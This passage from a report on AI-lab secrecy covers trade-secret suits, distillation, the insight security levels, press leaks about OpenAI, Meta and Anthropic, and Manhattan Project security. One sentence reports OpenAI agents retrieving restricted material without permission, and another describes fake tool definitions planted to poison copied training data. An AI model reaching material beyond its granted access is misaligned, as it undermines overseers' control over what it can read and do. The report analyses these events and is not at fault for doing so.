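Courts have had more trouble with cases where the alleged recipient is another American lab. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of its shares, quit three days later and taken secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI. It also alleged that Li, with a criminal lawyer present, had admitted in writing to the theft and to trying to hide it. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still open in June 2026.

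A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

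xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and wanted to know how xAI had made Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June, and this time xAI may not amend it. As Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) explains, she considered it routine to ask job candidates about their earlier work. If a court treated such questions as a push to leak, any employer who asked them might be liable. OpenAI said that Li had never worked for it and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets.

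Nobody has shown, then, that any of xAI's secrets reached OpenAI. Lin's rulings concern OpenAI's conduct, so they leave open whether Li took anything.

### Researchers who change jobs

Even without taking any files, Li would have known how xAI trained its models. Every researcher who moves to a competitor brings such knowledge, and California, where many leading labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that would prevent these moves. Confidentiality agreements still apply afterward, but a lab can't ask for the return of what a researcher remembers, as it can with documents. It is also hard to separate a lab's secrets from a researcher's general skill.

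Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several had worked on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in a 2020 paper. Anyone could read the paper, but the people who had done the work also knew what they had tried and abandoned.

Knowledge of what doesn't work may be the easiest thing to pass on. Suppose a lab spends four months and a great deal of computing power on a method that fails. If one of its researchers later joins another lab and tells a colleague "I wouldn't bother with that", the new employer is spared much of that effort. The researcher hasn't taken any documents and may not even think of the information as a secret.

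Outsiders can't measure how much labs gain from hiring each other's researchers, because labs don't publish what their new hires taught them. Hiring could well be the most valuable of all the routes, since a new colleague, unlike a stolen document, can answer questions, explain why a recipe works and notice when someone is applying it wrongly. That would also help explain why labs pay so much to recruit each other's staff, although they are mostly paying for work the researchers have yet to do.

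### What outsiders learned about GPT-4

Some leaked details are never traced to a source. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size or architecture, citing competition and safety. In June the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a longer account, reporting that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, divided among 16 "experts", and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

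Both accounts described a mixture of experts, a model in which only some of the parts work on any given piece of text, which makes a very large model cheaper to run. They differ on the number of experts but give almost the same total size, since eight experts of 220 billion parameters each add up to 1.76 trillion. The accounts came either from one source or from two sources who knew roughly the same thing. OpenAI didn't confirm the figures.

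Staff, a former employee or a business partner may have leaked this, but outsiders could have inferred some of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly work out a model's architecture from its benchmark results, its answers and how quickly it responds, a property they call observability. Others can see at once that a model "reasons" at length before it answers and start trying to build one like it, but a trick that makes training more stable may leave no trace in the finished model.

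The reports were more useful to competitors as encouragement than as instructions. Researchers at Google had published work on mixtures of experts years earlier, so the idea was not secret. But competitors could learn that OpenAI had apparently built its most important model on the idea and that it had worked at that scale. This would be useful to a team choosing between two expensive designs, though the team would still have had to solve the practical problems of training such a model itself.

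### Distillation

A competitor can also learn from a model by using it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on abilities that the original model's owner spent heavily to develop. The competitor learns little directly about the original's architecture or training data, and still needs its own chips, engineers and base model.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Labs do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it among the ordinary ways to make a model cheaper to run. The American complaint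 is about copying another company's model. Building a competing model this way breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, but distillation is not illegal in itself.

Close observers disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

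DeepSeek shows why this is hard to settle. Its models V3 and R1 nearly matched leading American models on several benchmarks in late 2024 and early 2025, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, among which they count distillation from reasoning models. They also note that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A company with that much equipment and a strong research team would have made progress anyway, but nobody outside it can say how much more slowly.

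Distillation probably helps a company catch up more than it helps it take the lead, because the company trains on answers from a model that already exists. Labs can block suspicious accounts, limit how much anyone may ask, or hide parts of a model's reasoning, but they can't prevent distillation completely because their business depends on giving customers useful answers.

AI labs can also try to spoil the data that competitors copy from them. According to The Hacker News, the leaked code of Claude Code showed that Anthropic had been adding fake tool definitions to the program's requests so that a competitor who collected the traffic would train on corrupted data. This defence worked best while competitors didn't know about it. The accidental leak weakened it, because competitors could then look for the fake definitions and filter them out.

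### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Most of the 44 attack methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list also apply to weights. Six are new: getting information out of former employees, drawing it out of current ones in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, spying on a workplace from outside, spying on it from inside, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

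Five of the six depend on watching people, talking to them, or what they remember. A single one of these methods might be enough to obtain an idea, but they would be at most a small step in a larger operation to obtain weights.

RAND's rule that weights stay on servers eliminates whole categories of attack, but a similar rule for ideas would be extremely difficult to follow because many people need to know them. Researchers have to discuss a training method to improve it, and engineers outside the original team may need to understand it before the lab can use it.

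Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable an idea is and how complicated it is. Complicated ideas are harder to take out of a lab, but the most valuable ideas aren't necessarily complicated, so a lab can't protect only a few large, obvious ones.

Their main answer is compartmentation, as in weapons programs. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to defend against the same five classes of attacker that RAND used for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the corresponding level for weights.

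| Level | Some of the measures it adds for ideas | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI tools for internal tests, software that detects intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, limits on copying and screen capture, monitoring of unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
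| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications and social media posts | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
| ISL5 | Vetted staff, nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience even when systems fail |

They think any lab could introduce most of the first two levels quickly, and that many leading labs may already have done so. They expect that a lab could reach the third while still looking like an ordinary company. The fourth and fifth could take years to prepare, especially the buildings and staff vetting, and might be impossible without government help.

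The third level should have stopped Ding. Limits on copying text between programs could have blocked his use of the Notes app, and the level also calls for software that prevents sensitive data from leaving the network. But Google already had such software, as well as analysts who looked for suspicious logins. A lab can install the listed measures and still not watch the alerts closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their levels as minimum requirements, and Google's experience suggests that meeting them may not be enough.

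Compartments could also limit what a departing researcher knows, which no exit procedure can do. But they would slow research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and the fifth level would forbid anyone to work in two of the most sensitive ones. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely agreed that strict measures would hurt productivity and that weaker ones would not stop a capable state, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worthwhile.

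How closely a lab guards an idea should depend partly on how long the idea will keep it ahead of competitors. If the lead will last only a few weeks, slowing the lab's own research to protect the idea may do more harm than a theft would. But the lab can't always tell how long the lead will last when it decides who may know about the idea.

AI systems have made compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase may reveal material from one compartment to an employee who has no access to it. Security staff at leading labs told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they were increasingly worried about this. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, some of its AI agents retrieved restricted material from the company's research computers without permission. Both the agents and the material were OpenAI's, so this was not a leak to an outsider, but a lab that gives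 its agents wide access now has to control what they can read as well as what its employees can.

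## Why do AI labs' plans and internal disputes reach the press?

Someone who tells a journalist about a lab's plans or disputes usually wants the story to come out, while a spy has good reason to keep a theft quiet. Leaks to the press are therefore much easier to find than losses of weights or code. They are also easy to misread, because the people who talk choose what to tell and often belong to one side of the dispute.

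### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, posted a document inside the company arguing that Google was losing its lead in AI. He thought the main threat came from freely available models such as Meta's Llama, which had leaked a month before, rather than from OpenAI. He wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the author the day after the text became public.

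The memo took about a month to leak. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, explained that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server and had allowed them to republish it. They checked that it was genuine, removed links to Google's internal pages, and warned readers that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Nobody has publicly identified the person who shared it. Many Google employees could probably have copied it by then.

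The programmer Simon Willison read the memo the same morning and, in *Leaked Google document* (2023), called it the most interesting writing on language models he had seen in a while. He thought the analysis would stand up even if the document were fake. People valued the memo mainly for its argument, which an outsider could have made.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later told an interviewer that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. The leak embarrassed Google and gave supporters of open models a slogan, but there is no sign that it changed what Google did.

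### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, at about noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023. It told the public within about an hour, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

The plan to fire Altman had not leaked. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the board, later testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. That autumn he discussed it with three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At their request he sent them a 52-page memo, which accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would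 just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever thought he had probably shown the memo to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had given him most of its screenshots. He had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI. So only a handful of people seem to have known about the plan, and they kept it secret. Altman got five to ten minutes' notice, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, got little more.

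After the announcement, about 770 employees and a number of investors had information they could give reporters. By Saturday morning, Mollman (2023) had described Sutskever as a key figure in the turmoil. That weekend, Axios obtained an internal memo stating that "malfeasance" was not the reason for the board's decision, and The Verge reported that the directors were discussing Altman's return. Other reporters learned which new directors the investors had in mind. On Monday, 745 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it. Altman had returned by Wednesday.

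The sources for most of these stories are still anonymous, but Altman's side had an organised press operation. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later described it in a New Yorker investigation, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. Altman ran a "war room" from his house. Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, urged him to campaign aggressively on social media, and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, passed criticism of the board to the journalist Kara Swisher.

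Not all of this was leaking, since Chesky didn't work for OpenAI and criticism of a board is not a secret. It is also unclear which briefings OpenAI had authorised, because the two sides were fighting over who ran the company.

The directors said much less in public. Fortune (2023) reported that a week after the firing, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was still asking what had scared Sutskever enough to do it. Reporters had followed the negotiations almost hour by hour but learned much less about the reasons for the firing.

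One leak may have misled people about why the board fired Altman. On 22 November, reports based on sources inside OpenAI described a secret project called Q*, which could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. The board had supposedly heard concerns about it shortly before the firing, which encouraged a theory that the directors had panicked over a dangerous breakthrough. But the passages of Sutskever's memo that he has discussed under oath are about Altman's honesty and treatment of colleagues. The theory could still be partly true, because the board may have had other worries.

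### What came out later

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned the non-profit mission he had funded. The suit let his lawyers demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial, in depositions. It became the richest public source on Sam Altman's firing, which books and further leaks also described.

| When | What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
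| December 2023 | The board had heard complaints that Altman was abusive | Press leak |
| May 2024 | Toner's reasons for firing Altman, including inaccurate information about safety processes | Interview with a former director |
| March 2025 | Sutskever had waited for a board on which Altman's allies had no majority | Reporting for an article and a book |
| Late 2025 | The length of Sutskever's memo, how he sent it, and who supplied the evidence | Deposition in the Musk case |
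| Early 2026 | Emails, messages and parts of other depositions | Evidence unsealed by the court |
| April 2026 | More of what Sutskever and other staff had written about Altman | Press leak |
| April and May 2026 | Executives' private texts and diary entries | Trial |

Compelled testimony is disclosure but not a leak, because a witness in a deposition has a legal duty to answer unless a lawyer has grounds to object. Sutskever's lawyer used such objections to stop him from saying what his stake in OpenAI was worth. Musk's lawyer withdrew a different question when it touched on material under a protective order, a court's instruction to keep evidence confidential. Only parts of the transcript are public, and giving a reporter the sealed pages would have been a leak even though the testimony in them was compelled.

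Distinguishing leaks from court disclosures matters for judging how well OpenAI keeps secrets. *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, by the newsletter Sources, reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages of evidence at once. Counting those pages as leaks would make OpenAI's staff seem far less discreet than they were.

Testimony can also be used to check leaks. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an article about Altman's firing by Keach Hagey, who was writing a book about him. OpenAI's lawyer read parts of it to Sutskever when he testified. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He rejected a line saying that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He had not spoken to Hagey and didn't know who had. The article got his plan right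 and his expectations slightly wrong, which is what one would expect from secondhand sources, though two sentences are a very small sample.

Sutskever's memo had the same weakness. He had taken Murati's word for several episodes without asking the people involved, and said it "didn't occur" to him to check. He now says he has learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. The memo is better evidence of what Sutskever believed than of what Altman did. A law firm hired by OpenAI found in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", though OpenAI published no written report.

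Some of the testimony added detail to earlier news stories, such as the reports of a possible merger with Anthropic that appeared within days of the firing. Sutskever said he had joined a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend, that the proposal would have put them in charge of OpenAI, and that he was "very unhappy about it". He recalled the talks ending almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He didn't know which side had approached the other.

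Other documents show how much people outside the company knew at the time. On the Sunday after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of communications with his understanding of why the board had acted. The email became public more than two years later and is available on Internal Tech Emails, a site that republishes messages from court records.

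The trial began in late April 2026. Murati claimed in her evidence that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's model, did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had made a similar allegation in his memo, but admitted in his deposition that he knew of it only secondhand and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes texts Murati sent Altman during the crisis, including one in which she called the outlook "Directionally very bad".

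On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation. It found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December, but the evidence is already public regardless of the outcome.

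### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on a confidential Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters story as carried by Global News.

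Reuters did not name its source. The document was a working manual for employees and contractors, so many people must have had access to it, and any of them might have found those passages disturbing enough to pass on. It is also unclear how long the rules had been in force.

Meta reacted unusually quickly. Reuters sent it questions in early August, and Meta removed the passages about children before the story ran. It confirmed that the document was genuine. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta also stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

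Senator Josh Hawley, who had also complained to Meta about Llama, opened an inquiry. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and final version of the rules by 19 September, along with a list of the products they governed. He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had applied. Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. After the leak he wrote to the company again, in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, citing the Reuters story. The leak gave both senators something more specific to ask about than a general worry about chatbots.

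### The Mythos draft

Claude Mythos seems to have leaked by accident before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. On 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that a draft of the announcement was in a public data store. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the software Anthropic used to publish its website made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve files without logging in.

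Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the store for Fortune and counted close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Most were old banners and logos. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a PDF described a retreat for European chief executives at an English country house. Anthropic closed the store the same day and blamed human error. It is unknown how long the draft had been readable or who else had found it.

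*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft, a marketing text, described a new class of model, larger and more expensive than Anthropic's existing Opus models, with much higher scores on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic had finished training the model, considered it "far ahead" of any other at hacking, and planned to give early access to organisations that would use it for defence. When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model.

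Anthropic lost control of the timing but apparently little else. It went ahead with much the same release plan in April. Competitors and criminals got less than two weeks' warning, and the criminals could not yet use the model.

### Why people talk

The OpenAI crisis was easy to leak because hundreds of people knew something about it, and what they knew could be told in a few words. An employee could have passed on the whole secret by texting a reporter "the board is talking to Sam again." Ridenour's point about operational secrets also applies to boardroom discussions.

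People on both sides also stood to gain from talking to the press. Investors and staff had more reason to hold out for Altman if they believed he would return, so a report that he was negotiating could make his return more likely. A director who thought the firing was justified had a reason to explain why, although the board's lawyers may well have advised silence. Government officials leak for similar reasons when they are losing an internal argument.

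Reporters competed hard for each detail, and a good story can win them prizes as well as readers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* records a $15,000 award for coverage of Meta, including the company's willingness to expose users to "AI manipulation".

Talking to a reporter is much less risky than taking code. Linwei Ding copied files, which left records in Google's logs and led to a criminal conviction. Someone who describes a meeting over the phone may leave no record on the company's systems, and a company of 770 people has many possible suspects. The company can fire a leaker it catches, and some labs have made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise them, but suing over a leaked quarrel would give the press another story about it.

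Before 17 November, almost all of these conditions favored secrecy. Few people knew about the plan to fire Altman, and the directors would have lost their advantage if he had heard of it. Sutskever's precautions may have helped, but the directors' shared motive for silence probably mattered more. The plan stayed secret even though it could have been put in a sentence as easily as the later negotiations, so brevity alone doesn't explain why a secret leaks.

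The other cases fit the pattern less neatly. The rulebook is 200 pages long, although one shocking line from it is brief. Whoever shared the Google memo may have wanted to win an argument about open models or just found it interesting. Nobody had to leak the Mythos draft, because a badly chosen setting exposed it to outsiders who looked. Nolan suggests that AI coding tools are making such searches easier, because they can scan a large store of files and spot naming patterns that a person would miss.

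All four cases are also ones that became public. Labs presumably have many disputes that never do, and there is no way to count them. Even in the OpenAI case, Sutskever's lawyers have a second memo he wrote, which criticises Greg Brockman, the company's president. They had not given it to Musk's side when Sutskever testified in October 2025.

### Could a rival have used any of it?

These disclosures contained very little that would help a competitor train a better model. Sernau's memo came closest to technical advice. In it he recommended LoRA, a method for adapting an existing model with little compute, but researchers had already published it in 2021. A competitor might have learned more from his complaint that Google was neglecting LoRA, because it concerned Google's priorities.

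The Q* reports revealed that OpenAI was working on mathematical reasoning and had made some progress. The Mythos draft revealed that Anthropic had trained a larger model and thought the result was worth the expense. Both could encourage a rival to invest in the same work, as the rumours about GPT-4's design may have done, but neither included a method. Meta's rulebook could have saved some work for a company that wanted to copy its rules.

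The court case produced one interesting technical admission. On 30 April 2026, lawyers cross-examining Musk asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. He answered "Partly", and called the practice common among AI companies. Competitors learned something about how xAI worked, but not how to do the same, and because Musk said it on the witness stand, it wasn't a leak.

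This may be partly because journalists would rather report on feuds than on training settings, and a reporter might not be able to tell whether a technical detail was important. An insider who wanted to sell technical secrets would also do better to approach a competitor than a reporter. So the lack of technical detail in the press is only weak evidence about whether such detail is leaking elsewhere.

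### Do these leaks do more good than harm?

The Meta case is the best argument that leaks do good. Several departments had approved the rules, so the company's own checks had failed, and outsiders could not object to a policy they had never seen. Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because such rulebooks are among the best descriptions of how these systems are supposed to behave. Meta gained no competitive advantage from hiding the passages it later removed.

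Defenders of leaks also point out that labs decide for themselves what to call confidential. An employee who thinks a company is misleading the public can report it internally, but the people who receive the report may be the ones responsible. Even OpenAI's board, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, could not keep him out after dismissing him.

Fear of leaks, however, can make a company's decisions worse. Sutskever restricted his memo to a few people, so few could correct it. He didn't blame secrecy for his failure to check the claims, and he attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience. Still, a director who is afraid to consult anyone is more likely to rely on one person's account. Fear of disclosure may also discourage people from keeping records. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class in what not to put in writing* quotes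 Brockman's diary: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Executives who read that may stop keeping diaries, which would leave courts and investigators with less evidence.

Leaks to the press also harm security, though the harm is hard to measure. Staff who get used to discussing work with reporters may become easier for a spy to approach, because a friendly stranger asking about the office could be a reporter or a spy. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted listed talkative employees among their main worries. But if a lab responds by hunting for everyone who speaks to the press, its security staff may spend their time on embarrassing stories while someone else copies the training code. The hunt also gives employees reason to suspect that security measures are there to protect the executives.

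In some kinds of cases, leaks are probably not the public's main check on the labs. Sworn testimony about the OpenAI firing was fuller and more reliable than anything reporters got that week, but it came about two years later, and only because a billionaire with a grievance could afford to sue. Leaks and formal checks also contribute to each other. Hawley's inquiry grew out of a leaked document, and OpenAI's lawyer used Hagey's article to question Sutskever.

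Labs could make some leaks unnecessary by publishing more. Willison wanted them to be more open about how they decide what their chatbots may say. A company that published its full rulebook would lose some privacy and draw complaints, but it would have learned about the passages on children before Reuters did, and probably before any chatbot followed them.

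## What did the Manhattan Project hide, and from whom?

Security officers on the Manhattan Project spent much of their time on people who talked too much, and from late 1943 they investigated about two leaks a day. Even so, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 surprised the Japanese, nearly all of Congress and most of the people who had helped build it, though not Joseph Stalin, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years.

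### The official count

Late in 1944 General Groves commissioned a secret history of the project, which eventually filled 36 volumes. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, only a handful of copies existed. Volume 14, on intelligence and security, became public in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes its main figures:

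- more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people
- more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, which security staff corrected
- about 100 suspected cases of espionage
- about 200 suspected cases of sabotage

Suspected cases are easily reported as confirmed ones. Investigators never definitely traced any sabotage to enemy agents, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, yet the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) counted 200 acts of sabotage, along with 100 "confirmed" cases of espionage. At a plant in Tennessee, somebody drove nails through the covering of vital power cables, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. When the first giant magnets at another Tennessee plant failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt.

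Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk, and an employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. Investigators judged some cases harmless. In one, in 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium-235, which they contrasted with the infinitely greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The college could have learned about uranium without a source inside the project, because physicists had published freely on splitting it until 1940.

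Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the project's workforce at about 130,000 at its peak. *The Smyth Report*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017), puts the total over the project's whole life at around 500,000. That is about one recorded leak for every 330 people, a low rate, but it counts only the leaks that somebody noticed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that the history also reflects a mistaken belief that no substantial information had reached foreign spies.

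### Censorship by request

During the war American newspapers and broadcasters censored themselves under a voluntary code. The federal Office of Censorship told them which subjects to avoid, but it could do little more than rebuke editors who ignored it. PBS summarizes the office's guidelines as telling reporters to ask themselves, before publishing, whether they would like to have the information if they were the enemy.

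In February 1943 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, proposed adding atomic energy to the list of subjects the press was asked not to discuss. Groves worried that this might do more harm than good, because editors asked not to mention uranium would learn that it was important. Nathaniel Howard, the censorship office's assistant director and a former Cleveland newspaper editor, insisted that there was no other way to keep the project out of the press. On 28 June the office's director, Byron Price, asked editors and broadcasters to say nothing about atomic energy, atom smashing, cyclotrons or several elements, including uranium, thorium and radium.

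Total silence would have looked odd where people could see the project being built. At Hanford, in Washington state, the Army moved about 1,200 residents off their land to build plutonium reactors, and the land cases went to court. The censors let local papers cover this news as long as they didn't reveal what the land was for. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the site, promised the papers the full story when it broke. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him saying he kept the promise on the day the first bomb fell. The Army was stricter about Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and tried to keep any mention of it out of print.

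The project's own censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR that a story in some major newspaper broke the atomic secrecy rules every couple of weeks. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. At almost the same time, Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system referring to secret production there of a weapon that might end the war. The censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread far. The president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, did not know what the laboratory did, and he gave a speech about a big secret laboratory working on a death ray.

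Wellerstein (2013) ranks a Cleveland Press article of 13 March 1944 first in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. Its author, the columnist Jack Raper, had returned from a holiday in New Mexico with a story about a "mystery city" called Los Alamos. Raper gave its rough location, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He had heard that no mechanic there was allowed to finish a piece of work, and that people nearby had heard tremendous explosions. He didn't know what the place was for, but the local theories he collected included poison gas and a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

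Wellerstein thinks Raper's story was more dangerous than a wilder one that happened to come closer to the truth, because it sounded authentic enough to follow up. A foreign agent who read it would have had a place to look and the name of a theoretical physicist. Raper apparently needed no source inside the project. The security chief at Los Alamos thought that Raper had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*, and that nobody could have prevented it.

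Groves made sure no other paper picked up the story, and the Office of Censorship stopped Time magazine from running a follow-up. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned Raper was in his sixties.

Security officers could be oversensitive too. Two of them summoned Abe Krash, editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, over a profile of Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They said the article might alert enemy agents to military research. Krash later called this "kind of preposterous", since anyone who had lunch in the university's dining hall could see Enrico Fermi and other famous physicists there.

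### Germany, Japan and the American public

No German or Japanese agent seems to have acted on the Cleveland story or on any other. The project's leaders expected a vigorous German espionage campaign and found no evidence of one. It is hard to know how much credit their security deserves. Wellerstein told WQXR that Axis intelligence in America was not very good. He adds in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* that the Germans and Japanese weren't looking for an American bomb, because they didn't think anyone could build one during the war. So Groves's system never had to withstand a competent Axis search.

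Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that the project's security staff also tried to keep its secrets from wartime allies and to hide its existence from American politicians and the public. They largely succeeded at home but did not keep the secrets from the Soviet Union.

The project's leaders worried about Congress because it controlled their funding. Wellerstein thinks Congress was a bigger threat to the project than any foreign power, because it could have shut the project down. For a while the leaders paid for the work out of the Army's general engineering budget. By early 1944 they needed at least $600 million for the coming year, which was too much to hide from everyone. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June, and these leaders steered the money through committee without telling their colleagues. According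 to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's 2021 review of Wellerstein's book, Groves later counted seven members of Congress who had been officially informed, which matches the two meetings.

In February 1945, Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, challenged this arrangement. He had heard rumours of waste and wouldn't approve the next budget without more information. Stimson persuaded him not to object on the House floor, but had to promise him a visit. In May, Engel and four other members spent two days touring the Tennessee plants and went home satisfied.

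Franklin Roosevelt did not even tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the Manhattan Project. Truman learned of it only when he became president in April 1945, by which time Stalin already knew.

Most of the project's workers knew as little as Congress did. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of them knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Managers split up blueprints and orders for raw materials so that nobody could infer the purpose from one piece. At one plant they gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that compartmentation had delayed the bomb by 18 months because nobody put together related facts held in separate compartments. His complaint was common among the scientists, but Groves believed that compartmentation had made people more efficient by keeping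 them to their own tasks.

People with good contacts knew more than the rest of the public. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes Wellerstein's view that the Army's atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. PBS claims that reporters knew about the bomb two years in advance and kept quiet. Reporters in general can't have known, given Raper's theories about engine-stopping beams, but a few in Washington may well have. If so, the project stayed secret partly because they chose to cooperate.

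### What the Soviet Union obtained

Soviet intelligence had advantages that the Germans lacked. The Soviet Union was an American ally with a large diplomatic staff in the United States, and communism appealed to many educated people, including some scientists.

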